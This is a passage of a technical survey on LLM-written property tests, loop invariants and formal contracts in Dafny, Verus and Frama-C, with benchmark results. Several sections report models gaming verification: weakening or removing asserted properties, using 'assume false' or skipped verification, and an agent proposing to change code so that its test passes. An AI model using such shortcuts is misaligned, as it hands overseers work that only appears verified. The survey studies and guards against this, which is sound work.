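Property-testing agents normally take their rules from the code and its documentation. When a model has written both, both can contain the same misreading of the original request, so the request is a better source of rules if it is detailed enough.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested how much the detail matters. They gave models short requests for Python functions that left some edge cases unstated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for the resulting code. In one condition it saw only the request and an instruction to cover edge cases, and in the other it also saw a list of the rules. A comparison on 30 buggy programs separated the effect of the rules from that of planning:

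| What the tester received | Bugs caught |
|---|---|
| the rules as a checklist | 30 of 30 |
| the rules as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| an instruction to plan the tests, without the rules | 2 of 30 |

The design partly guarantees this result, because most of the bugs violate rules that the request omitted. The false alarms are more informative. Tests written without the rules rejected 33% of the correct programs, while tests written with them rejected none. The false alarms arose because the model had guessed what should happen in the unstated cases.

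Shukla and colleagues tested 25 complete applications, including imitations of Instagram and GitHub, that coding agents had built from product requirements documents. They used two testing agents, both running Opus 5. One wrote its first properties from the requirements before reading the code, and the other saw only the code.

| Properties from | Tests written | Failing tests | Failing tests tied to a bug | Distinct bugs |
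|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements first, then code | 566 | 204 | 193 (95%) | 126 |
| Code only | 1,384 | 193 | 186 (96%) | 113 |

The two agents together found 169 different bugs, but only 70 of these were found by both. Bugs found only from the requirements tended to break a rule about how the product should behave, while those found only from the code more often involved malformed input.

The 95% precision is much higher than in the other studies, but the evidence for it is weaker. The judge was another copy of Opus 5, and no maintainers were involved. Shukla and colleagues checked 25 of the bugs by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. The testing agents had also discarded failures they considered false alarms.

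A chat application in the study shows how requirements can help a testing agent. The application's requirements allow a member with the right permission to remove another member of equal rank. The server followed this rule, but the code that decides whether to show the "remove" button did not. Both testing agents found the mismatch. The agent that was given only the code proposed changing the server to match the button, which would have made its test pass but violated the requirement.

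### Bugs that remain hard to catch

The postconditions missed the archive bug because they covered only normal returns. A test that calls the program from outside can also require an exception or an error message. About 6% of the tests that Naziri and colleagues sampled check that a program rejects an invalid input.

Rules that involve several calls are also awkward to write as the postcondition of one method. Endres and colleagues give the example of a stack, where removing an item just after adding it should return the same item. The postcondition of either method would need extra variables to record what the other did. A property-based test can make both calls, though finding the right sequence of calls is harder than finding a single input. Opus 4.8 found 88% of the planted bugs triggered by one condition on the input, and 76% of those that involve several calls.

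One such bug was in the imitation of Instagram. According to the requirements, a request to follow a public account takes effect at once. The testing agent tried this from six starting points, such as a user who had previously unfollowed the account, or one whom the account had blocked and then unblocked. The request failed only when the user had already asked to follow the account while it was private. In that case, a new request made after the account became public stayed pending. An assertion on the follow method could state this rule, but it would catch the bug only if somebody carried out that sequence of actions.

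Some documented behaviour is hard to observe. The manual for cronie explains which lines in its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it has classified a line. The agent got around this by using an unrelated limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote a file with exactly 1,000, added the line being tested, and checked whether the program reported an error. Naziri and colleagues point out that this test required knowledge from outside the property.

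Undocumented intent is a more basic obstacle, because a model can only guess at it. In the Python library requests, the class `LookupDict` is built on Python's dictionary type, so the agent tested whether it behaves like a dictionary. It does not, and a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was never meant to. The agent also reported that a function for the date of Easter in python-dateutil sometimes returns a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the Julian calendar, though they agreed that its behaviour was confusing. In both cases the code violated a reasonable property, but the behaviour was not a bug.

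## Inferring invariants and annotations from the code

A model can write annotations for a program from its code, even when nobody has documented what the program should do. A verifier needs some of these annotations even if a person has already written the contract, and the most important are loop invariants. A verifier cannot check a loop for every possible number of passes, so it checks one arbitrary pass and relies on the invariant to summarize what happened before it.

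### Three conditions for a loop invariant

This Dafny method adds up the numbers in an array. The function `SumTo` defines the sum of the first `i` numbers so that the contract can refer to it.

```
function SumTo(a: array<int>, i: nat): int
  reads a
  requires i <= a.Length
{
  if i == 0 then 0 else SumTo(a, i - 1) + a[i - 1]
}

method Sum(a: array<int>) returns (total: int)
  ensures total == SumTo(a, a.Length)
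{
  total := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant total == SumTo(a, i)
  {
    total := total + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Let P be what holds just before the loop, B the loop's condition, S its body, Q the postcondition and I the invariant. The standard rule, as Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give it, has three conditions:

1. P ⇒ I: the invariant is true at the start.
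2. {I ∧ B} S {I}: each pass preserves it.
3. I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q: when the loop stops, it is strong enough to give the postcondition.

The invariant above meets all three. At the start, `i` and `total` are both 0. If `total` is the sum of the first `i` numbers before a pass through the loop, it still is after the pass adds `a[i]` and increases `i` by one. When the loop stops, `i` is at least the length of the array, and the bound on `i` makes it exactly the length, so `total` is the sum of the whole array.

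Suppose a model keeps the bound on `i` but replaces the line about `total` with `total >= 0`. A test on `[3,5,2]` would not expose the error, but an array containing only −4 makes the invariant false after one pass through the loop, so Dafny rejects it under condition 2. If the model instead writes `i == 0 ==> total == 0`, the invariant is true and Dafny accepts it. Dafny then fails to prove the postcondition, because the line does not restrict `total` once `i` is above 0.

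Condition 2 must hold from every state that satisfies the invariant, including states the program never reaches. In a loop adapted from an example by Wei and colleagues, `x` starts at 3 and grows by 7 on each pass, and the goal is to prove that it never equals 700. The statement `x != 700` is true on every pass, but it fails condition 2 because 693 satisfies it and the next value after 693 is 700. The invariant `x % 7 == 3` works because it also excludes 693.

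In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) asked GPT-4o to satisfy one condition at a time on 210 problems. It succeeded 45% of the time on the starting condition, 40% on the final condition and only 15% on preservation. Each condition is trivial to satisfy alone, since the invariant `true` satisfies the starting condition and preservation, and `false` satisfies preservation and the final condition. GPT-4o was evidently trying to write meaningful invariants, and these most often failed to stay true after a pass through the loop.

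With up to 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4o found a full invariant for 40% of the problems, and for 78% when the prompt included instructions and worked examples. Both figures somewhat overstate the model's ability, because Akhond and colleagues drew their problems from a set in which every problem already had a known valid invariant.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the summing loop's condition is mistakenly `i < a.Length - 1`, so it skips the last number. If the programmer wrote the contract, verification fails whatever invariants the model adds, because the program returns 8 for `[3,5,2]` and the contract requires 10. Verification also fails if an invariant is false. With a fixed contract, then, a wrong guess wastes time but can't make a program that violates the contract pass. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues more generally that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense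 in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and makes the model try again.

If the model also writes the contract, it may read the faulty loop and produce this:

```
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures total == SumTo(a, a.Length - 1)
```

With a matching invariant, the program verifies. The contract describes the code exactly, and the bug is now part of the specification.

Kleppmann's argument also assumes that the model cannot tamper with the contract or switch off the check. In Dafny, the statement `assume false` makes everything after it provable, and the attribute `{:verify false}` skips verification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) blocks such shortcuts and stops models from replacing a postcondition with `true`.

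*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) also checks that every original clause of the contract is still in the file. As described, that check would let through an extra precondition, such as `requires false`, which would make the contract vacuous. The system relies on a second model to review the file and catch tricks of this kind.

### DafnyBench

The main test with fixed contracts is Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues' *DafnyBench* (2024), a set of 782 verified Dafny programs, 556 of them from GitHub and the rest from two earlier benchmarks. The researchers deleted every invariant and assertion from the program bodies without marking where they had been. The model has to restore enough of them for the program to verify, without changing its contract.

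True invariants are sometimes not enough for verification to succeed. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), which presents a system for writing Dafny annotations, gives the example of a method that reports whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The model's invariants correctly tracked the count, but verification failed. The version that verifies also asserts that the whole array equals its slice from beginning to end. This is obvious to a reader, but Dafny did not apply it until the program stated it.

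About 27% of the programs verify with no added annotations, which inflates every score. The last column below excludes these programs, assuming that each system succeeded on all of them.

| Date | System | Programs verified | Share of those needing annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, up to 10 attempts | 67.8% | 56% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | 85% |
| September 2025 | several models pooled | 96.8% | 96% |
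| January 2026 | DafnyPro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.2% | 81% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one attempt | 68.5% | 57% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 20 attempts | 92.7% | 90% |

The pooled figure comes from Bursuc and colleagues, who counted a program as solved if at least one model verified it. Unlike a high accept@5, it is directly useful because the verifier identifies the right answer, so a programmer could run several models and keep whichever file passes. The figure may be an underestimate, since some of the models ran on only part of the benchmark.

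Much of the progress depends on using the verifier repeatedly. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well in a single attempt as Claude 3 Opus did with ten in 2024. The best models of 2024 scored about 54% on the first attempt and levelled off near 65% after five. Loughridge and colleagues suspected that these models made poor use of Dafny's error messages. AxDafny, which uses the verifier repeatedly and records its earlier failures, scored 24 points higher than a single attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

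Better scaffolding can also make up for an older model. *DafnyPro* beat the previous best result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 16 points, although Breen and colleagues note that about 10 points of its score came from a hand-made library of hints. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model reached 68%, the same as Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024.

The GitHub programs and their annotations were public by the end of 2023, so they may be in newer models' training data. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because memorized annotations should show up on the first attempt. GPT-5.5 verified only 54.6% of the programs on one attempt, but 88.9% with AxDafny.

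Breen and colleagues also built a harder test from 250 competition problems, in which the model receives the contract and writes both the program and its annotations. AxDafny produced verified solutions to 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Of its 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems, 38 passed the competition's own tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none returned a wrong answer. This is roughly what we should expect from a fixed contract, because the contracts specified the right output but not speed, so the model could choose slow programs that were easy to verify. Dafny's translation into Python made them even slower.

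### True invariants that do not help

Some verifiers can find invariants on their own, so a model's suggestion helps them only if it leads to a proof sooner. Wei and colleagues measured this on 866 C programs from a software verification competition, each with loops and a final assertion to prove. The model proposes one invariant, and the solver, UAutomizer, checks in parallel whether the invariant is true and whether the assertion holds if the invariant does. If both checks succeed, the assertion is proved.

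GPT-5.2, the best of nine models, wrote an invariant that the solver could confirm for 710 programs (82%). But with a 60-second limit, its suggestions helped solve only 21 programs that UAutomizer could not solve alone. With a 500-second limit, that number fell to one.

Wei and colleagues looked at 50 cases in which the solver had run out of time, taken from the three best models:

- 19 invariants were identical to the assertion, and 4 more were nearly so
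- 9 were trivial, such as a simple bound on a variable
- 7 were false
- 5 were strong, but the proof was still too slow
- in 6 cases the invariant was right and the original assertion was false

False invariants were thus a minor problem. Models more often wrote true invariants that did not help the solver, such as `i == 0 ==> total == 0` in the summing loop. A benchmark that checked only whether invariants were true would have missed this.

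The gain is also small because UAutomizer already does well on these programs. On a separate set of programs, chosen because UAutomizer can't solve any of them within ten minutes, GPT-5.2's invariants led to proofs for 24.

### Contracts inferred from Java and C code

Two tools from 2024 set the pattern for generating contracts from code. SpecGen, for Java, prompts a model for annotations and returns the verifier's error messages to it. If some conditions still fail, the tool mutates them, for example by replacing one comparison operator with another, and keeps a variant that the verifier accepts. AutoSpec, for C, combines a verifier with static analysis, which examines code without running it. It refines the model's candidates until they are satisfiable and sufficient for the proof. AutoSpec used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (*A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis*,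 2025), both long out of date. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) reports that AutoSpec verified 79% of its benchmark programs, about 1.6 times as many as earlier methods.

Filtering and mutation both use the code as the standard for judging specifications, as ClassInvGen's filter does for C++ invariants. If a model writes the right postcondition for the loop that should sum every number but skips the last, a filtering tool discards it, and a mutation tool searches for a variant that fits the faulty code. AutoSpec is safer when a person supplies the final goal of the proof, because a condition fitted to faulty code will not be enough to prove that goal.

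In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) criticised this early work for using small benchmarks (SpecGen's has 120 programs) and for checking only whether the contracts verified. Their own benchmark, FormalBench, has 700 Java programs and evaluates specifications for consistency and completeness. They count a specification as consistent if OpenJML proves that everything it states is true of the program. A complete specification states every property that holds for the program, and they estimate completeness by the share of mutants that violate the specification.

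Both definitions judge a specification against the code, not against what the code was meant to do. The faulty contract `total == SumTo(a, a.Length - 1)` would count as consistent with the faulty loop, and nearly every mutant of that loop would violate it. This isn't a problem in FormalBench, because Le-Cong and colleagues checked by hand that each program behaves as described.

The models, from 2025 or earlier, did badly. With a plain prompt, the best model produced a specification that verified for about 11% of the programs. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate with any prompt, 16.6%, when the prompt split the task into simpler steps. OpenJML rejected another 56.8% of that model's specifications and could neither verify nor reject the rest. On programs with loops, success rates were below 10%.

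These rates are far below those on DafnyBench, partly because the task is larger. The model must write the contract as well as the invariants, in a notation it has seen less often, and a single error makes the attempt fail. Java's integers, unlike Dafny's, also have a maximum size, so a Java version of the summing loop would need a precondition ensuring that no partial sum exceeds it. Le-Cong and colleagues list misjudged arithmetic bounds among the common mistakes. When they changed a program without affecting its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables, models that had succeeded on the original failed on the new version in 27% to 39% of cases.

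The completeness scores are much higher, mostly between 75% and 100%, but they appear to cover only specifications that verified. An older version of Meta's code model scored 100% with a success rate of 0.1%, or about one program out of 700. Le-Cong and colleagues also compared the measure with human judgement on 20 specifications. Those that people considered complete scored 91% on average and those they considered incomplete scored 77%, so a score in the eighties is weak evidence that a specification is complete.

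### Rules, a plugin and three models on C code

Conventional tools can also write annotations from code, which makes them a natural baseline for language models. Beg and colleagues used Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, to compare five sources of annotations on 355 C programs: a script that applies fixed rules, Frama-C's RTE plugin, and three language models, each with one attempt and no feedback. The RTE plugin adds conditions that rule out run-time errors such as division by zero. Frama-C turned the annotations into proof goals, which four solvers tried to prove.

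| Source of annotations | Runs per solver | Average share of goals proved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 145–149 | 94–95% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | 132–134 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 173–177 | 81–82% |
| One of the two conventional tools | 111–115 | 99% |
| The other conventional tool | 203–207 | 72–73% |

The paper's tables are inconsistent about which conventional tool scored 99%. A summary table gives that figure to the plugin and the lower one to the script, but the run counts in the detailed tables suggest the reverse. Beg and colleagues conclude that the conventional tools are more reliable than the models. These numbers support that conclusion for only one of the two tools, since the other has the lowest average of all five.

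The comparison is weak evidence about accuracy because each source creates its own goals. A tool that generates only easy goals can score close to 100%, and an annotation that is always true counts as a success. Beg and colleagues found such trivial conditions, especially among those from the models. The number of runs also differs. If each run is one program, DeepSeek's 94–95% covers only about two-fifths of the 355 programs, and GPT-5.2's lower score covers half.

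One of the script's rules shows how a contract can copy the code. When a function has the form "if C, return E₁, otherwise return E₂", the script writes a postcondition stating that the result is E₁ if C holds and E₂ if it does not. Applied to a faulty absolute-value function, the rule would produce this:

```
/*@ ensures x > 0 ==> \result == -x;
    ensures !(x > 0) ==> \result == x; */
int absolute(int x) {
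  if (x > 0) return -x;
  else return x;
}
```

The function returns −5 for 5, and every goal is provable.

### Rules that do not come from the code

A model can write all the annotations and still find bugs if the property it has to prove comes from elsewhere. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the model built the specifications from the projects' existing fuzz tests and proved that 239 entry points do not crash under stated conditions. The system that *Pre-QED* discusses also builds specifications from existing fuzz tests.

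The requirement not to crash did not depend on what the code did, so a bug could block the proof instead of becoming part of the contract. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, takes about 64 MB of input to trigger, so it is hard to find with random tests. But the guarantees are narrow, because a library that never crashes may still return wrong results.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports another Anthropic experiment, on 21 known bugs in four projects, including the database SQLite. Claude Mythos 5 either received the rule that the code breaks or had to infer it from the source code, so the results give an idea of how much worse a model does when it has to infer the rule.

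| Method | Bugs found with the rule | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proof | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an agent | 20 | 11 |

The rule also indicates where to look, so the difference overstates how much models lose by having to infer intent. But the results without the rule show that a model reading faulty code does not always mistake the fault for intended behaviour. This ability has improved quickly. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

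## Judging a contract that a verifier has accepted

If a model writes the contract as well as the annotations, an accepted file establishes only that the program and the contract agree. The contract can still be too weak, as Wang and colleagues show in *VerusEval* with `min_sublist`, which returns a shortest list from a nonempty collection of lists. The generated contract requires the result to have the minimum length but not to come from the collection. For the collection {[1,2], [3]}, the right answer is [3], but the contract also allows [9]. Verus accepted the file because the program's results do have the minimum length.

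### Proofs with little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often an accepted program has any postcondition. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system in which a model writes a Dafny program and a compiler translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs written for the HumanEval exercises, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition. For the others, Dafny proved basic properties, such as that the program terminates and never reads past the end of an array. Of the 1,625 accepted programs, 355 (22%) failed at least one EvalPlus test.

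The missing postconditions are probably due more to the prompt than to the model. Vempaty and colleagues kept the original system's worked example, in which a method without a postcondition is followed by checks on single inputs. Dafny assumes those checks hold while it verifies the file and tests them only when the program runs.

The same team built a second system, which rejects any contract whose postcondition doesn't refer to a separately written specification. On 687 LeetCode problems from VeriContest, it produced 1,545 fully verified Rust programs, of which 229 (15%) failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests. The contracts failed more often than the programs. Of the 1,316 programs that passed both the proof and the tests, only 535 (41%) also passed VeriContest's checks on the precondition and postcondition. Some of the other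 59% may have failed only because they lacked the required equivalence proof.

### Files that no longer contain the original problem

Acceptance is also misleading if the model has changed the program or the property it was supposed to prove. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from 2025 and earlier on 630 C programs, each with an assertion to prove. The models returned the whole program with their annotations added, and Frama-C checked it. Xu and colleagues then checked whether each file had the same code structure as the original and still contained every original assertion.

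No model left every file intact. Depending on the model, between 9% and 63% of the files for older programs contained changes, and between 18% and 73% of those for programs from a 2025 competition. The success rates below are averages for a single attempt:

| Programs | Extended reasoning | Accepted by Frama-C | Accepted and unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 2025 | no | 23.7% | 17.9% |
| before 2025 | yes | 38.1% | 30.8% |
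| 2025 | no | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | yes | 12.4% | 10.2% |

Between a sixth and a third of the apparent successes disappeared. In the worst case, Llama 3.3's success rate on the 2025 programs fell from 3.6% to 0.25%.

These losses overstate how often models appeared to cheat deliberately, because the comparison also excludes harmless edits. One model turned a global variable into a macro, which made no difference to the proof. Another model had to prove that every element of an array is 0, and replaced the assertion with one that allows a 1 at indexes above roughly 16 million. The array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the two assertions are equivalent. But Frama-C no longer had to prove that the exception never applies, which was part of the task.

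A tool can prevent such changes by inserting the model's annotations into the original file, as AutoSpec does. With AutoSpec, Llama 3.3 succeeded on 51.5% of the older programs at the first attempt, compared with 4.3% when it returned whole files. Part of the gain came from the verifier feedback that AutoSpec gives the model, since the rate without it was 31.9%.

### Acceptance as evidence about the program

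A programmer may care less about the contract than about whether the accepted program is correct. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *VerusEval*, studied C programs from programming contests, and their results can be used to estimate how often an accepted program is correct. The models received a description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a contract for Frama-C to check. They ran without extended reasoning on 500 correct and 903 incorrect programs.

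| Model | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Accepted incorrect programs whose contract repeated the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 27 of 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 36 of 69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 48 of 83 |

If half of all programs were wrong, an accepted program would be right about 87% of the time with GPT-5.5's contracts, 67% with DeepSeek's and 61% with GPT-5.4 mini's. Acceptance is therefore useful evidence that a program is right when GPT-5.5 writes the contract, but weak evidence when either of the other two does.

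All three models copied the bug more often than they wrote a contract too weak to expose it, though for DeepSeek the difference was small. The labels come from running each contract on test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgement (κ between 0.51 and 0.57), so these proportions are approximate.

A failed verification was much harder to interpret. Frama-C failed to verify three-quarters of the correct programs even with GPT-5.5's contracts. Most contracts for incorrect programs failed verification, as they should, but only about a quarter of those programs received a contract that the study classified as matching the description.

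### Three checks on an accepted contract

*VerusEval* applies three checks in turn to judge the contract itself. Here (P, Q) denotes the generated precondition and postcondition, and (P₀, Q₀) denotes those of the reference.

The first check is for vacuity and needs no reference. Verus tries to prove that the precondition P is false for every input, and then that the postcondition Q is true for every input and output. If either proof succeeds, the contract is vacuous. This catches only the most extreme errors, because a postcondition passes if it rules out even one output.

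The second check runs the contract on concrete cases, about 15 per task. A model and a set of simple rules propose the cases, and Verus and the reference program confirm their labels. There are three kinds:

- For a right input-output pair, P must accept the input and Q must accept the output.
- For a wrong output, P must accept the input and Q must reject the output. Without the first requirement, a contract could get credit for rejecting a wrong output merely because it excludes the input.
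- For an invalid input, P must reject it or the program must crash on it. The second alternative is generous, because a crash can hide the fact that the precondition is missing a condition.

In *VerusEval*, a contract passes a case only if Verus can prove the required result, so a good contract can fail because Verus couldn't find a proof. Yang and colleagues, who test specifications in Rocq, instead count a wrong output as rejected unless a model proves that the specification accepts it, which lets some permissive specifications through.

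The third check compares the contract with the reference on all inputs and outputs. Verus tries to prove four implications:

| Implication | Possible error if the proof fails |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | precondition too strict |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | postcondition too permissive |
| P ⇒ P₀ | precondition too permissive |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | postcondition too strict |

If Verus proves all four implications, the two contracts are equivalent. For `min_sublist`, the preconditions are the same, and any result that satisfies the reference postcondition Q₀ also satisfies the generated postcondition Q. Only Q ⇒ Q₀ fails, because [9] satisfies Q but violates Q₀.

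The table lists a failed proof as a "possible error" because the failure doesn't prove that the contracts differ. The implication may be true but too hard for Verus to prove on its own. It may also be false only for inputs that both preconditions exclude, since the second and fourth implications compare the postconditions on every input. For example, two contracts for finding the smallest number in an array might both forbid empty arrays. If their postconditions differ only on the empty array, the comparison would still fail.

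Proofs of equivalence can go wrong in the opposite direction, depending on what they compare. CLEVER, the Lean benchmark, requires a proof that a program meets the generated specification on all inputs if and only if it meets the reference specification on all inputs. If no program can meet either specification, this is true however much the two differ. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had proved two such equivalences. Comparing the conditions separately for each input and output, as the four implications do, avoids the problem.

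### Results on 7,081 accepted files

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to files from four systems that generate Verus code: AlphaVerus, AutoVerus, StarVerus and VeruSAGE. Three of the systems don't normally write contracts and proofs together, so the team adapted them to do so. The systems used five models, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and two from DeepSeek, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The systems produced 13,716 files for 762 small tasks. Verus accepted 7,134 files, of which 7,081 contained a target function that the team could assess.

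Of the 7,081 contracts, 42.3% passed all three checks and 53.5% were flagged by at least one. The remaining 4.2% had no flags, but at least one check did not finish. Only 104 contracts were vacuous. Verus proved 17 of them equivalent to their references, so those references must have been vacuous too.

Of the flagged contracts, 44.7% had a concrete counterexample or a proof of vacuity. Another 55.0% were flagged only because Verus failed to prove one or more implications. The confirmed cases are about 24% of all accepted contracts. Verus failed to prove equivalence for about 53%, but these contracts are not necessarily all defective. The share that really differs from the reference is between these two figures, and some of the differences are due to errors in the reference.

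Acceptance was still some evidence that a contract was correct. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts equivalent to their references, compared with 14.5% of contracts in files that compiled but failed verification.

Concrete cases flagged errors in 23.6% of the contracts that the verifier had accepted, but passing them was a poor guarantee that a contract was correct. Among the 4,749 contracts that passed every available case, Verus proved only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Some of the other 36.8% must also be equivalent, for the reason given above, but it would be surprising if all of them were, given only 15 cases per task.

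Newer models still write contracts that a verifier accepts but that are wrong. In Ma and colleagues' experiment on project issues, Claude Opus 4.8 had to supply a program that verified against each specification it wrote, but the auditors rejected many of the specifications.

### Testing the test cases

Wang and colleagues altered 395 accepted contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to their references, to find out which errors concrete cases miss. They changed each contract in a known direction by adding or removing a clause, or by changing a comparison such as `n > 0` to `n >= 0`. They kept an altered contract only if Verus still accepted the file and confirmed that the meaning had changed, which left 943 altered contracts.

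| Error introduced | Altered contracts | Detected by the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too permissive | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too permissive | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition too strict | 72 | 0 |

The cases detected 81.8% overall. The numbers in the second column are uneven because a verifier tends to catch two of the errors by itself. Verus rejected 729 of 845 files when the team loosened a precondition, and 691 of 948 when they tightened a postcondition.

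The 72 tightened postconditions are the ones that the verifier accepted. Running the program can't show that they are too tight, because Verus has proved that the program satisfies each of them on every allowed input. The correct input-output pairs in the test set come from running the reference program, which presumably gives the same outputs, so those pairs satisfy the tightened postconditions too.

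Suppose the contract for `min_sublist` required the earliest of the shortest lists, and the program happened to return that one. Given a collection with [4] before [3], the program would return [4], and the contract would accept it. The error would appear only if someone tested the contract with [3], an equally acceptable answer that the contract would reject. That answer has to come from the description or from a different program.

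Most of the misses in the other rows occurred because the test set happened to lack the inputs that would have exposed the error. In one task, the team deleted the condition `N > 0` from a precondition that also required the array to have length N. Every invalid input in the set had an array of the wrong length, so the altered precondition still rejected all of them. An input with N = 0 and an empty array would have revealed the change. A good set of invalid inputs therefore includes, for each condition, an input that violates only that condition.

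All of these rates come from tests on small, deliberate edits. Models' own errors may be easier or harder to detect, as the comparison of natural and planted mutants showed for programs.

### Why acceptance rates make a poor ranking

In *VerusEval*, the acceptance rate was an unreliable substitute for checking the contracts, because it often favored the system with worse contracts or exaggerated the difference between two systems. With GPT-4o, Verus accepted AutoVerus's files for 77.0% of the tasks and StarVerus's for 73.4%, but only 87.4% of AutoVerus's contracts passed the check for a vacuous postcondition, compared with 99.6% of StarVerus's. With Qwen3-Coder, StarVerus's acceptance rate was 20.6 points higher than VeruSAGE's, but the shares of their contracts equivalent to the reference differed by at most half a point.

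Among models, too, a higher acceptance rate did not mean better contracts. Within StarVerus, DeepSeek-Reasoner had an acceptance rate of 88.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 64.6%, but their contracts were about equally good on tasks where the team could score both. DeepSeek-Reasoner's contracts were equivalent to the reference slightly less often than those of two models with lower acceptance rates.

These averages include contracts from files that failed verification, so they measure how well each combination writes contracts in general. They are also based on only one attempt per task. When the team added worked examples to the prompt, acceptance in StarVerus rose by 17 to 38 points, and most measures of contract quality also improved. A rising acceptance rate can therefore be a sign of better contracts, but confirming it requires checking the contracts themselves.

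### Contracts that are stronger than the reference

The four implications also show whether a contract is weaker or stronger than its reference. Of the 3,765 contracts with at least one failed implication, only 599 (15.9%) clearly fit the expected pattern, in which the contract is too weak, as with `min_sublist`. For 1,599 (42.5%), Verus proved the first two implications but failed to prove one or both of the others. These contracts are at least as strong as the reference, and the programs satisfy them.

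A contract that demands more than the reference may be wrong, like the one that requires the earliest list, or it may include something the reference omits. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the reference is more likely to have an omission if several models add the same guarantee. They selected references for review if, among other signals, at least six accepted contracts from at least three models mostly showed this pattern.

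These signals picked out the 61 suspicious references, 36 of them probably defective. Two judges had agreed on 57 of the 61 before an expert settled the labels. The defects were of four kinds:

- 20 references lacked a guarantee
- 7 stated a condition wrongly, such as a range of values
- 6 were vacuous
- 3 concerned a property that a Verus contract can't express

The 59% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the team chose references that looked suspicious and nobody reviewed the other 701. The judges also compared each reference with its program, not with the original task, so they could not have noticed a misreading of the task that appeared in both.

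One of the defective references was for `min_array`, which returns the smallest number in an array. It didn't require the result to be an element of the array, the same kind of omission as in `min_sublist`, but here in the benchmark's own answer. According to a comment in the file, the condition was lost in translation from Dafny. All 11 accepted contracts for the task, from five models, included the condition, and the comparison flagged them for it. Wang and colleagues added it to the reference, along with the loop invariants needed to prove it, and Verus then proved 10 of the 11 equivalent. The last one failed only because the comparison covers empty arrays. This is only one repair, but it shows that a faulty reference can make good contracts look wrong.

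Proving programs correct does not reliably expose faults in a specification. Sosso and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of CLEVER's faulty reference specifications. Most of those 34 were too weak. The proof stage exposed only about half of the faulty references, and comparing specifications with each other exposed most of the rest.

The benchmark *Vero* (2026) lets a model report errors in the benchmark itself by proving that the reference program violates its specifications, that no program could satisfy one of them, or that several contradict each other. Its developers used such proofs to correct errors that had survived type-checking and human review. All three kinds of proof expose specifications that demand too much or the wrong thing, but they would not expose a reference specification that merely omits a guarantee, like the one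 for `min_array`. Finding that omission requires a second output that the reference specification also accepts. Silva and colleagues look for this kind of evidence when they try to prove a specification weak without any reference.

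## Proving that a specification is strong or weak

A comparison with a reference revealed the flaw in `min_sublist`. Without a reference, no tool can prove that a contract matches the intent, but a tool can sometimes prove whether the contract allows only one output for each input. For example, it is possible to show that the contract for `min_sublist` accepts both [3] and [9] for the same input without knowing which is right. Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to find such proofs. For each contract, it tries to produce a certificate, a Dafny file that proves the contract strong or weak and that anyone can check again.

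### Counting the allowed outputs

Silva and colleagues call a contract strong if it allows at least one input and accepts exactly one output for each allowed input, and weak if it accepts more than one output for some allowed input. A vacuous contract allows no input, and an infeasible one accepts no output for some allowed input. An output includes both the method's return value and any changes it makes to existing data. They define "vacuous" more narrowly than most studies do, since they count a postcondition that accepts every output as weak.

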